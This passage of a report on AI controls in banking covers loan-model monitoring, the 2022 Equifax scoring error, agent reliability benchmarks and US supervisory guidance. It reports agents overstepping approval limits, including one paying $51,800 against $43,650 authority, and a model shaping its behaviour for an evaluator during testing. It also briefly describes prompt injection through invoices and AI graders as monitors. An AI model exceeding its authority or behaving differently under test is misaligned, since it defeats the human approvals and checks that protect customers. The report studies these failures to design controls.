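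Automated checks can cover every decision. If two applications a day normally arrive with no recorded income and a fault raises that number to 12, a daily count will show the increase on the first day. But a check like this detects only the kinds of faults that someone anticipated.

### Slow feedback from loans

For loans, the default rate is the most informative measure but also the slowest. Even a borrower who never pays takes three months to fall three payments behind, and the bank counts defaults over a year, so it has complete results for its first loans only after a year. By then, at 1,200 approvals a day, it will have made 300,000 loans with the same model. If 5% of them default instead of the expected 4%, the bank will have 3,000 more defaults and $9 million less profit than expected.

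One month's 25,000 loans would be enough to tell a 5% default rate from a 4% one, because the bank would see about 1,250 defaults instead of 1,000, while chance moves the count by only about 30. More loans wouldn't help, because the bank would still have to wait for the defaults to happen. The number of borrowers who miss their first payment gives an earlier hint, although some of them have only forgotten and pay a week later.

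### Fast feedback from blocked cards

Card fraud is different because the bank can check with the customer at once. A model scores each payment in a fraction of a second, and the bank blocks the most suspicious ones. It then texts the customer to ask whether she made the payment, and she may answer while still at the till.

A hypothetical bank processes a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model blocks 70% of the fraudulent payments and 0.2% of the genuine ones. That amounts to 700 frauds and about 2,000 genuine payments a day, so roughly three in four blocks are mistakes. At an average of $200 per fraud, the model prevents $140,000 of losses a day. It is worth using if a wrongful block costs less than about $70 on average, including the cost to the customer. Most people just try another card, but someone who has only one and needs fuel at night may lose far more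 than $70.

If a software update doubles the wrongful blocks and 60% of customers answer the message promptly, the number who reply that the payment was theirs rises from about 50 an hour to 100. Chance would change that number by only about seven, so the bank can spot the problem within about an hour, after about 80 additional wrongful blocks. It can then reverse the update, but that doesn't undo the harm to customers already affected, such as someone who missed a train because of a block.

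Customers' replies to text messages quickly reveal payments the model wrongly blocked, but not fraudulent payments it let through. The bank may not find out about those until the customer reads her statement, perhaps weeks later. A bank that adjusted its model only in response to the replies would keep making it more lenient, because it would hear about wrongful blocks first. Unanswered messages can also distort the figures. If the bank counted each one as a stopped fraud, it would record about 1,500 stopped frauds a day instead of 700.

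The average error rate per payment doesn't show how often individual customers are wrongly blocked. If wrongful blocks were spread evenly, a customer who makes 40 payments a month would have about an 8% chance of at least one each month. The blocks are probably concentrated on certain customers, because a model that treats foreign payments as suspicious will repeatedly block frequent travellers and people who send money to relatives abroad. The bank should therefore also count wrongful blocks per customer.

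### Equifax's wrong scores in 2022

Equifax, one of the largest US credit bureaus, sells lenders credit scores and the summary facts used to calculate them, called attributes. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022, and some attributes then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. The affected attributes included the number of credit inquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account, according to the property news service Inman (2022). The scoring formulas worked as designed, but on wrong inputs, until the error ended on 8 April.

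Estimates of the Equifax error's reach differ because they count different things. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that Freddie Mac, a government-backed mortgage company, told its clients that about 12% of the scores released in the period may have been wrong. Most of the errors were small. Inman, relying on an anonymous source in another trade publication, reports that about 9% of scores moved by ten points or less and fewer than 1% by more than 20. According to the CFPB order, more than 600,000 people had scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more.

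Equifax says that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right that a lower score changes the decision only for people close to a lender's cut-off. A lower score can still raise the interest rate for people the lender approves.

Equifax discovered the error in March, within about two weeks of making it, partly fixed it on 6 April and finished on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. It took much longer to tell others. Some companies in the mortgage business knew by the end of May, but Equifax notified the lenders and insurers concerned in the summer. Equifax (2022) published a statement on 2 August, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported the error, according to Fortune (2022).

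Lenders learned of the error late, and their usual monitoring would probably not have revealed it sooner. If a quarter of the wrong scores, or 3% of all scores, had moved from one of five equal bands into the next, the stability index would have been about 0.009, less than a tenth of the lowest customary alarm level. A person reviewing each application would have been unlikely to notice the error either, because a score of 655 looks no more suspicious than one of 680. Equifax says the underlying credit reports were correct, so a reviewer could have found the error by comparing an attribute with the full report, but few would do that for a $3,000 loan.

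Equifax itself could have found the error by running a random sample of people through both the old and the new code. If the new code changed 12% of scores from the start, a sample of 24 people would have had a 95% chance of including at least one changed score. Such a check belongs to change control, the rules for who may alter a live system and what they must test first. The settlement with New York requires Equifax to update those rules, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

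A second coding error from the same month lasted longer. It duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files, so one unpaid bill could look like two. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, according to the CFPB order. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020, some of which may have gone unnoticed for two years.

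Equifax later paid Pennsylvania a penalty of $470,000 plus $15,000 in costs. In January 2025 it agreed to pay New York $725,000 in a case covering about 76,000 residents, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The same month, the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in handling customers' disputes. Equifax consented to that order without admitting or denying the findings.

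By far the largest sum is a $100 million class settlement for around 4 million people (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A federal court gave it preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). It is not yet final, and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to DiCello Levitt, a law firm for the plaintiffs. The settlement comes nearly five years after the error and amounts to about $25 a person before legal fees.

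### Repairing the harm

Fixing the software protects future customers but doesn't help those the fault has already affected. To help them, the bank needs a complete decision log so that it can find every decision made with the faulty version, rerun each one with correct data and contact the people whose result changes.

Pricing errors are the easiest to repair. If an error raised the interest rate on a two-year, $3,000 loan from 12% to 16%, the customer pays about $136 too much, and the bank can refund that amount. But nothing on her statement shows that the rate should have been lower, so she is unlikely to ask for a refund and the bank has to contact her.

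After the Equifax error, fixing customers' rates depended on lenders and insurers as well as Equifax. Equifax offered to reimburse companies that corrected the rates, and dozens did so, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. Under the Pennsylvania settlement, Equifax kept accepting claims until the end of 2024, more than two and a half years after the error. Equifax advised people who thought they had been affected to contact their lender, but people who had never heard of the error had no reason to do so.

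Wrongful refusals are harder to put right. The bank can invite the customer to apply again, but she may have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost her job because she couldn't repair her car. A wrongful approval can also do harm if it leaves a customer with a debt she can't afford, and cancelling her remaining interest may not be enough. The bank can estimate and compensate for these losses, but it can't put the customer back where she would have been.

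### Whether monitoring can replace review

The fault that affects 10 customers a day would produce 2,500 wrong decisions in a year of 250 working days if nobody noticed it. If the bank had people review every application, and they caught half of these cases without anyone noticing the pattern, 1,250 wrong decisions would remain. At the 3% rate assumed earlier, the reviewers would also change almost 15,000 correct decisions to wrong ones.

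If the bank re-examines 1% of decisions after they are made, and its reviewers recognise only half of the faulty cases they see, it has a 95% chance of finding the fault within 60 days, before more than 600 customers are affected. With a 10% sample and about five reviewers, those figures fall to six days and 60 customers. For a fault that keeps repeating, monitoring works better than a reviewer who corrects each file without reporting the problem.

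Reviewers who record their corrections do better than that. If 48 reviewers catch five cases a day and someone reads all their notes together, the pattern should stand out within a week, after about 25 wrong decisions have gone out. Review before the decision also spares half of the affected customers a wrong decision from the first day. The bank has to weigh whether sparing a few dozen people justifies 43 more reviewers than the 10% sample needs, and whether those reviewers would introduce more errors than they prevent. The extra reviewers probably aren't justified for small loans, unless they are much more careful than assumed here, but they could be for payments that the bank can't get back.

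Monitoring does not have this advantage when an error doesn't repeat. If a model refuses one customer because of an unusual circumstance, such as a recent parental leave, the monitoring indexes won't change noticeably and a sample of decisions is unlikely to include hers.

A right to ask for a second look would help a refused applicant who has a letter from her employer, and it would cost much less than reviewing every file. If 5% of the 800 applicants refused each day asked for one, a single reviewer could read all 40 files. The refusal notice would have to tell her that she can send the letter. This still leaves out applicants who don't ask, so the bank should keep some refusals in its random sample.

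## Controls for generative and agentic AI

The loan model gives the same application the same score every time, and it changes only when the bank changes it. Testing and monitoring rely on both properties, which generative and agentic systems often lack. This section uses two invented examples to show the consequences. One is a chatbot that tells customers what a service costs, such as $35 for an urgent transfer. The other is an agent that pays suppliers' invoices for the bank's small-business customers. The agent starts 1,000 payments a day, worth $400,000 in total.

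### Why a passed test proves less

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from a range of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely candidate, the same question can get different answers. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran financial tasks 16 times each at temperature zero. Two small models produced identical text every time, but a much larger one did so only 12.5% of the time. They also cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to another large model produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processes several users' requests together and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, so a chatbot's answer to one customer can depend on how many other people are asking questions.

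Customers word the same question differently, and a model's answers can vary even when the wording is identical. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts to a small commercial model at temperature zero, and about 24% of the answers were distinct. With reworded prompts, the share rose to 57%. A differently worded answer does no harm if the fee it quotes is right, but Nicholson counted any change of wording as a difference, so these figures don't show how often the facts changed.

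Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong fee in 1 of every 100 answers to a particular question. As with the misread payslips, a validator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Testing 200 questions this way would produce 60,000 answers, which would take 1,000 hours to read at a minute each. Software can compare a stated fee with the fee table, so testing on this scale is feasible for fees. It is much harder for a question such as whether to use savings to clear an overdraft, which has several reasonable answers and many poor ones.

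Agents also vary in how they reach a result. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave an agent built on a 2025 model 50 invented cases of faulty financial data, three times each. The agent made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs, but a call to escalate the problem to a person was recorded in only one. A test that compared only final decisions would have missed this difference.

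A vendor that rents a model to a bank can change the model after the bank has validated it. National Law Review notes that the vendor may in turn rely on a company with which the bank has no contract. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating such systems only once may not be enough.

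The bank can detect many of these changes by running a fixed set of questions every day. If 500 questions normally produce five wrong fees and one morning produce 15, the increase is unlikely to be chance, and the bank can switch to prewritten answers while it investigates. It should also run the questions after changing its own software. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that the software around an unchanged language model alters its compliance with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs between models.

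### How errors accumulate

To pay one invoice, the agent may have to read the amount, find the matching order, look up the supplier's account, check the balance and do several other things. If it takes ten independent steps and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

About 96 of the 1,000 daily payments would then contain at least one error. Longer tasks fare worse:

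| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Assuming that errors are independent gives a share of correct payments close to the bottom of the possible range. For ten-step payments, that share would be 90% if no payment ever contained two errors, and 99% if all the errors fell on the same payments, such as those with badly scanned invoices. The agent can also recover from mistakes. If a check after each step led it to correct half of its errors, about 95% of payments would be right. Some errors, such as a misfiled note, also cost far less than a payment to the wrong account.

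### Recent tests on banking work

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, including credit analysis, loan payoffs and payments. Each model tried each task eight times. Half the tasks involved a simulated employee who supplied information, granted approvals and changed instructions. Between 34% and 55% of attempts met every requirement, depending on the model and the type of task.

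The best result came from GPT-6.1 Sol on the tasks without the employee. It succeeded in 55% of attempts, and on 8 of the 25 tasks it succeeded all eight times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all eight times on less than 1% of them. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, so a bank could in principle give it only the work it does reliably. Grok 4.7 was less reliable on the tasks with the employee. It succeeded at least once on 22 of the 25 but never all eight times on any of them, so a single demonstration of such an agent is very little evidence of how reliable it is.

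In one lending task, all 32 attempts failed a check on how much credit was available to pay suppliers. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much the borrower already owed but left it out of the calculation. On the tasks without the employee, agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to finish the work in 173 of them.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in customer service, which is closer to the chatbot. It scored separately whether an agent reached the right result and whether it followed the required process. In banking, seven models reached the right result in 94.3% of runs, but reached it through the required process in only 5.7%. For example, an agent might file a dispute correctly without telling the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. The 5.7% figure is harsh because one failed item, however minor, fails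 the whole run, and because most of the models were small or fairly old. Even so, a monitoring report that counted only correctly filed disputes would have shown almost none of these process failures.

In a third test, the agent must find the bank's rules itself in about 700 policy documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites published results in which leading models succeed around 25% of the time on a single try, and only about 40% of the time when they receive the relevant documents at the start. Newer models may have done better since. If the 40% figure still roughly holds, better search alone would not make the chatbot reliable.

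All three tests use simulated customers or employees, so they don't give error rates for a live bank. *Bank-World* has a single author, Rupawalla, who keeps its tasks private. Language models, including some of those tested, helped write the tasks. Agents may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. In one development run, a model split a $204 credit into $121 and $83, writing in its reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The split was harmless, but a bank that tests an agent before launch needs the agent to behave the same way afterwards.

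### Limits outside the model

Instructing an agent to obtain approval is a weak control. On nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, agents broke the approval rules in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they carried out the financial action. In 31 of these they acted without prior approval, in five they exceeded the approved amount, and in five they paid $20.47 less than approved. One agent had authority to transfer $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after reading that a revised request was still pending. Grok 4.7 broke no approval rules.

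The bank can prevent such breaches by not letting the agent release payments itself. The agent prepares a payment, and separate software releases it only if it finds an approval for the same payee and amount. Yu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which software submits an agent's draft after the customer confirms the details. Excluding the checks on submission itself, one model passed on both result and process in 20.8% of runs with this control and 18.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The control secures the step it governs but doesn't noticeably improve the agent's other conduct.

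Narrow permissions limit the harm an AI system can do if it makes a mistake or is attacked. A payment agent, for example, can be restricted to paying suppliers whose account details a person has verified, with no power to add a supplier or raise its own limits. This also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the AI in a document, such as an instruction in an invoice to pay a new account. If the attack works, the money can still go only to a supplier the customer already uses. Similarly, a customer service chatbot can have read access to the fee table but no power to waive a fee. It is safer still if the chatbot only selects the service and ordinary software inserts the price, because the chatbot then can't invent a price, though it may still select the wrong service.

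Rate limits reduce the damage when a fault causes harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow. The agent normally starts about two payments a minute, but a fault could make it pay old invoices again, averaging $400 each, at 30 a minute.

| Control | Paid out if a person stops it after 5 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| At most 4 payments a minute | $8,000 | $48,000 |
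| Automatic stop after 10 repeated payments | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Of these controls, only the automatic stop, often called a circuit breaker, works equally well when nobody is watching. But it catches only problems that someone anticipated, and regular rent payments could trigger it by mistake. The bank therefore also needs a kill switch that lets a person stop the agent for any reason. Both have to deal with unfinished work, because a stop halfway through a transfer could leave money debited from one account but not credited to the other.

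US examiners have been asking banks about kill switches, according to unnamed sources in The Daily Record (2026). A blog post by the vendor CIMCON, *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, cites a survey of 230 banking professionals in which 72% said they were least prepared for kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators. CIMCON concludes that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a faulty system. That overstates the result, because the answer combines two different tasks and a respondent's weakest area may still be adequate.

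The bank can also require a person to approve payments above a set amount. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily payments exceed $2,000 and together make up half the money. Approving those 50 at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours a day, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. The threshold should apply to each supplier's daily total as well as to single payments. Otherwise, an agent could unintentionally avoid approval by splitting one payment into two, as the model in the development run split its credit.

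To investigate a wrong payment, the bank needs a log of every step: what the agent sent to each tool, what the tool returned, any errors and retries, and which model version and instructions were in use. Khatchadourian's study shows how easily a log can lose this information. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it entered a default, and the log did not distinguish defaults from the agent's own decisions. In some cases the software also rewrote the records with empty tool results, so nobody could later check whether the evidence supported the decision. With a complete log of the chatbot's answers, the bank could find everyone who was wrongly told that an urgent transfer costs $15. According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests that banks may also independently verify that the repair of such an error is complete.

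Once the bank stops the payment agent, people have to take over. Two employees can handle 84 payments a day at ten minutes each, so more than 900 would wait. The bank needs to decide beforehand which payments come first, perhaps those that would incur a penalty if late. It should also sometimes run an afternoon without the agent to check that staff still know how to do the work. The chatbot is easier to do without, because customers can find answers to most fee questions on a page with the fee table.

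Few systems need all of these controls. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Certavixx Technologies argues, like the OCC, that controls should depend on what a system can do rather than on its type of technology. The company also considers how fast errors spread. On this view, the payment agent needs tighter limits than the chatbot even if both run on the same model.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

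Since people can't read 60,000 test answers, banks may turn to a second language model to grade the first. The OCC's framework includes this method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, among the kinds of testing that can provide evidence about controls. To find out whether the grader is any good, the bank has people grade some of the same answers and compares the results. Yu and colleagues did this for 120 recorded conversations. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

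| | Expert passed it | Expert failed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader passed it | 23 | 10 |
| AI grader failed it | 4 | 83 |

The two agreed on 106 conversations, or 88.3%. But a grader that failed everything would have agreed with the expert on 93, or 77.5%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

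The expert failed 77.5% of the conversations and the grader failed 72.5%. At those rates, they would agree on 62.4% of conversations by chance. κ is about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This probably overstates the grader's reliability, because Yu and colleagues had used the same conversations to refine it. The expert was also a software engineer, not a specialist in banking law.

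Kappa doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the grader makes, which is what matters to a bank. The grader let through 10 of the 93 conversations that the expert failed and rejected 4 of the 27 that the expert passed. Suppose a grader with those rates screened 10,000 chatbot answers a day, of which 200 stated a wrong fee. It would catch about 178 of the wrong answers but also flag about 1,450 correct ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. It might still be useful for choosing which answers people read, but using it to block answers automatically would frustrate a lot of customers.

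Two AI graders often agree closely with each other. In Rupawalla's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 on tasks without a simulated employee and 0.88 on tasks with one. Rupawalla cautions that this agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct, because both graders may make the same mistake.

There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes. In one *Bank-World* task, an agent had to credit a customer for returned goods and charge two processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. All four models, each from a different company, made this error. A checker that repeated the calculation in the same way would have approved the result. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) likewise finds that systematic omissions can pass a check that tests only for agreement.

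Adding checkers helps much less when they make the same mistakes as the chatbot. In the earlier example of 200 wrong fees, assume the bank withholds an answer if any checker objects. In the last column, the checkers share the chatbot's mistake on half of the wrong answers, so they never object to those.

| Wrong fees that reach customers | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
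| One checker | 22 | 111 |
| Two checkers | 2 | 101 |

The second checker catches nine-tenths of the errors the first one missed if the two share no errors, but it barely helps if half the errors are shared. Choosing a checker from another vendor may reduce the overlap, but the double-charged fees suggest it won't eliminate it. A simple comparison in ordinary software works better for anything the bank can look up, such as a fee or an approved amount. AI graders are more useful for questions of language, such as whether an answer misleads, as long as people keep regrading a random sample.

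### Asking a person before money moves

The argument for human approval is strongest where an action is hard to undo. For example, the bank may never recover money that the agent sends to a fraudster. Nobody can approve every chatbot answer while customers wait, and an error usually costs little enough that checking answers afterwards is sufficient. If the chatbot quotes a $15 fee for a transfer that costs $35, the bank can refund the $20 difference, although a customer who is told the fee is $60 and goes elsewhere is harder to compensate.

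Approval also matters because even an accurate agent needs authority to act. In one *Bank-World* task, a customer who had sold a truck wanted to keep some of the proceeds for payroll but hadn't said how much. In one attempt, the agent asked and learned the amount was $6,000. In another, it put all of the remaining $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account and offered to change this later. Under Rupawalla's grading, even a correct guess of $6,000 would have failed, because the decision belonged to the customer.

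The usual reply is that frequent requests turn approval into the formality the OCC warns about. If two employees must split the approval of all 1,000 payments in a 7-hour day, they have about 50 seconds for each. Most requests will be fine, which encourages automation bias. If they must approve only the 50 largest payments, they have almost 17 minutes for each.

Whether the other 950 payments can safely skip approval depends on the agent's reliability. The payments average about $210. At 99% reliability per step, about 91 of them would contain an error each day, and the bank would lose about $19,000 if it lost the full amount every time. Reviewing all 950 for ten minutes each at $40 an hour would cost about $6,300, so review would pay for itself if it prevented a third of that loss. At 99.9% per step, the most the bank could lose falls to about $2,000 a day, and full review would cost more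 than it could save. Given the recent tests, a bank shouldn't assume 99.9% reliability without measuring it on its own payments.

Payment size alone is also a crude trigger for human approval. A first payment to a new supplier, or any payment after a change of account details, should require approval even if it is small. The approver should see the invoice and the verified account details instead of the agent's summary, which may repeat the agent's mistake. As with loan reviewers, the bank can test approvers by planting a few false payment requests each month. If approvers let these through, the bank should first try sending them fewer requests to review.

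## What US bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors want the amount of checking to depend on what could go wrong, and they leave most of that judgement to the bank. In their main documents on models and AI, they don't ask banks to have a person approve every routine decision or to test every system fully.

### From SR 11-7 to the guidance of April 2026

For 15 years, US banks organised their work on models around guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued jointly in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. It covered model development, use, validation and governance, with effective challenge as its guiding principle. The FDIC later adopted it too, and in 2021 the agencies added a statement on models used to detect money laundering.

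SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but it was firm about what banks "should" do, including review every model at least once a year. This review could be much smaller than a full validation. Some small banks had apparently confused the two, because in 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require community banks, which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets, to validate their models annually. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely because of how often or how broadly it validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

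On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a joint text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. In it, the agencies describe what "sound practice involves" or what banks generally do, and they rarely use the word "should".

The new text also covers fewer systems. SR 11-7 defined a model as any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The 2026 definition adds the word "complex" and excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum. Banks could disagree about whether this covers the scorecard from the loan example, which adds up points for eight facts about the applicant. It is probably still a model, because developers set the points by statistical analysis, but a manager who wanted to avoid validation could argue that adding eight numbers isn't complex.

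### How materiality sets the amount of work

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies distinguish a model's inherent risk, the chance that it is wrong, from its materiality, the damage it would do if it were. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems in its data. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure, for instance, by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and the agencies generally see greater risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

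The more material a model is, the more rigorous its testing, validation and monitoring ought to be. SR 11-7 already allowed lighter treatment of less important models, but the new text builds everything around this idea. Here is how an invented bank might apply it:

| Model | Purpose | Exposure | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loan model | Manages credit risk | Almost $1 billion of loans | Full validation before use, close monitoring |
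| Ranking of money-laundering alerts | Helps meet a legal duty | No loans, but most customers' payments | Full validation before use, close monitoring |
| Forecast of replies to a mailing | Sells credit cards | A $200,000 postage budget | A short test, with results checked after each mailing |
| Forecast of queues at branches | Plans staff hours | A few hours of wages a day | An entry on the bank's list of models, with a periodic check |

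Either exposure or purpose can make a model material, so the alert ranking gets full validation even though no loan depends on it. For an immaterial model, listing and monitoring may be enough, as long as the bank watches for changes that would make it material. For example, the queue forecast would no longer belong in the bottom row if managers began using it to decide which branches to close.

Measuring exposure in dollars can understate how many people a model affects. The loan bank approves 1,200 loans of $3,000 on each of 250 working days, or $900 million a year. If customers repay over two years, a little under $1 billion is outstanding at any time. A model for 300 corporate loans of $20 million each would have six times the exposure, even though the small-loan model decides on 500,000 applications a year. The agencies allow a bank to count other kinds of business impact, but they don't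 mention the number of customers.

Supervisors also suggest assessing the combined risk of models. If a bank's loan, card-limit and overdraft models all use scores from one credit bureau, an error like the one at Equifax in 2022 would affect all three at once. A bank that had rated each model separately as a moderate risk would have underestimated the total risk.

### No call for a person to approve each output

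The April guidance does not call for a person to approve each output, however material the model. The closest passage warns that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, then recommends that people who use a model's output understand its limits, monitor its performance and supplement it with other analysis and information. That could describe a loan officer who reads an employer's letter, or an analyst who compares the whole portfolio's forecast with unemployment figures once a quarter. The analyst is the better fit for a text about models.

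When the agencies discuss human judgement, they want it tested the same way as a formula. If a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, they recommend comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes to find out how good that judgement was.

This guidance allows the loan bank either to let its model decide alone or to keep 48 reviewers, and the agencies take no position on which is better. They define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which most naturally means consequences for the bank. The guidance does not address whether applicants are owed a hearing, so it is weak evidence against the fairness argument for human review.

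### What the April guidance leaves out

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but a smaller bank may still need it if it uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. An online bank with $2 billion in assets, half of it in small loans approved by a model, would be a clear example.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI for banks of any size because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance applies to a loan model, for example, but not to a generative AI chatbot that quotes fees or an AI agent that pays invoices.

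Finally, SR 26-2 is not enforceable, although supervisors may still act on a violation of law or an unsafe practice. If the loan bank never compares predicted defaults with actual ones, an examiner can't criticise it for departing from the guidance. But the examiner could object if the bank kept basing loans on a model that badly understated defaults, and the losses threatened its finances.

Since 2 November 2026, a further rule has limited what OCC and FDIC examiners can do about such weaknesses. It sets new standards for a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to address. According to Crowell & Moring, to issue one, examiners now need either a violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation isn't enough by itself, although an examiner can act on the financial criteria before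 any loss occurs. The Federal Reserve has set out its own approach.

These standards could leave some harm to customers with no supervisory response. For example, a fault that wrongly refuses 10 good borrowers each working day would turn away 2,500 people over a year and, at $300 a loan, cost the bank $750,000 in lost profit. That is 0.0025% of assets for a bank with $30 billion, which is hardly a material financial risk. A mistaken refusal is not necessarily illegal either. If the fault also put false reasons into the refusal notices, the bank might have broken the law, and the examiner would have a stronger basis for acting.

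Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to drop their recent limits on supervisory criticism. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, she warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. Her main concern was cyberattacks, but her objection applies at least as well to the loan fault, because it harms customers long before it matters to the bank's accounts. The OCC's reason for narrowing its examinations of community banks is that examiners should spend their time on material financial risks. That priority is sensible for an agency worried about bank failures, but it does little to help someone wrongly refused $3,000.

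### The OCC's framework of November 2026

Bulletin 2026-54, which the OCC announced on 4 November, addresses the systems left out in April. The OCC's announcement page, *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC is the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically about AI. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order published in October.

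The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human controls appear under both control and oversight, and cybersecurity appears under both control and resilience. The last column applies each pillar to the invented agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

| Pillar | Components | Question about the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which suppliers may it pay, and from which accounts? |
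| Risk | Risk classification | Could the bank recover a wrong payment? |
| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops it from paying without approval? |
| Oversight | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting | Who watches it, and who answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff stop it and take over? |
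| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | What evidence shows that the stop still works? |

An agent can fail under the first pillar even if its work looks fine. According to Crowell & Moring, examiners may regard anything an agent does beyond its permitted role as a breakdown of control, however sensible the result. If the payment agent went beyond its role to pay a customer's tax bill on time, the customer might be grateful, but the bank's limits on the agent would have failed.

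The OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An agent that pays 99.9% of invoices correctly could still do serious harm if its few mistakes tend to be large payments to new accounts, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

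The framework applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It sets no enforceable standards and creates no new supervisory expectations, and the OCC tells examiners that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown point out that it largely uses permissive wording, such as "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners may still refer to it in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), so a bank would be unwise to ignore the questions in the framework.

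The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Human review is easier to justify for a document like this, which an agency issues once and many people rely on, than for decisions a bank makes 2,000 times a day.

### Four illustrative tiers

To show how consequences might affect controls, the OCC describes four tiers of risk. The profiles and examples below follow Crowell & Moring's account.

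| Tier | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payment agents, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
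| 3, moderate | Supports a decision with a mandatory human in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; fully under human control; no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

A system that approves or refuses a loan while the customer waits is therefore in Tier 1, and one that helps an underwriter decide is in Tier 2. In these examples, giving the final decision to a person lowers the risk by one step, from critical to high, but lending is still not treated as a routine office task.

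The fraud examples follow the same reasoning about reversibility. Releasing a hold on a suspicious payment is in Tier 1 because the money may be gone a minute later. Blocking a card isn't among the published examples. A block is easier to undo, but it can still leave a customer at a petrol station unable to pay.

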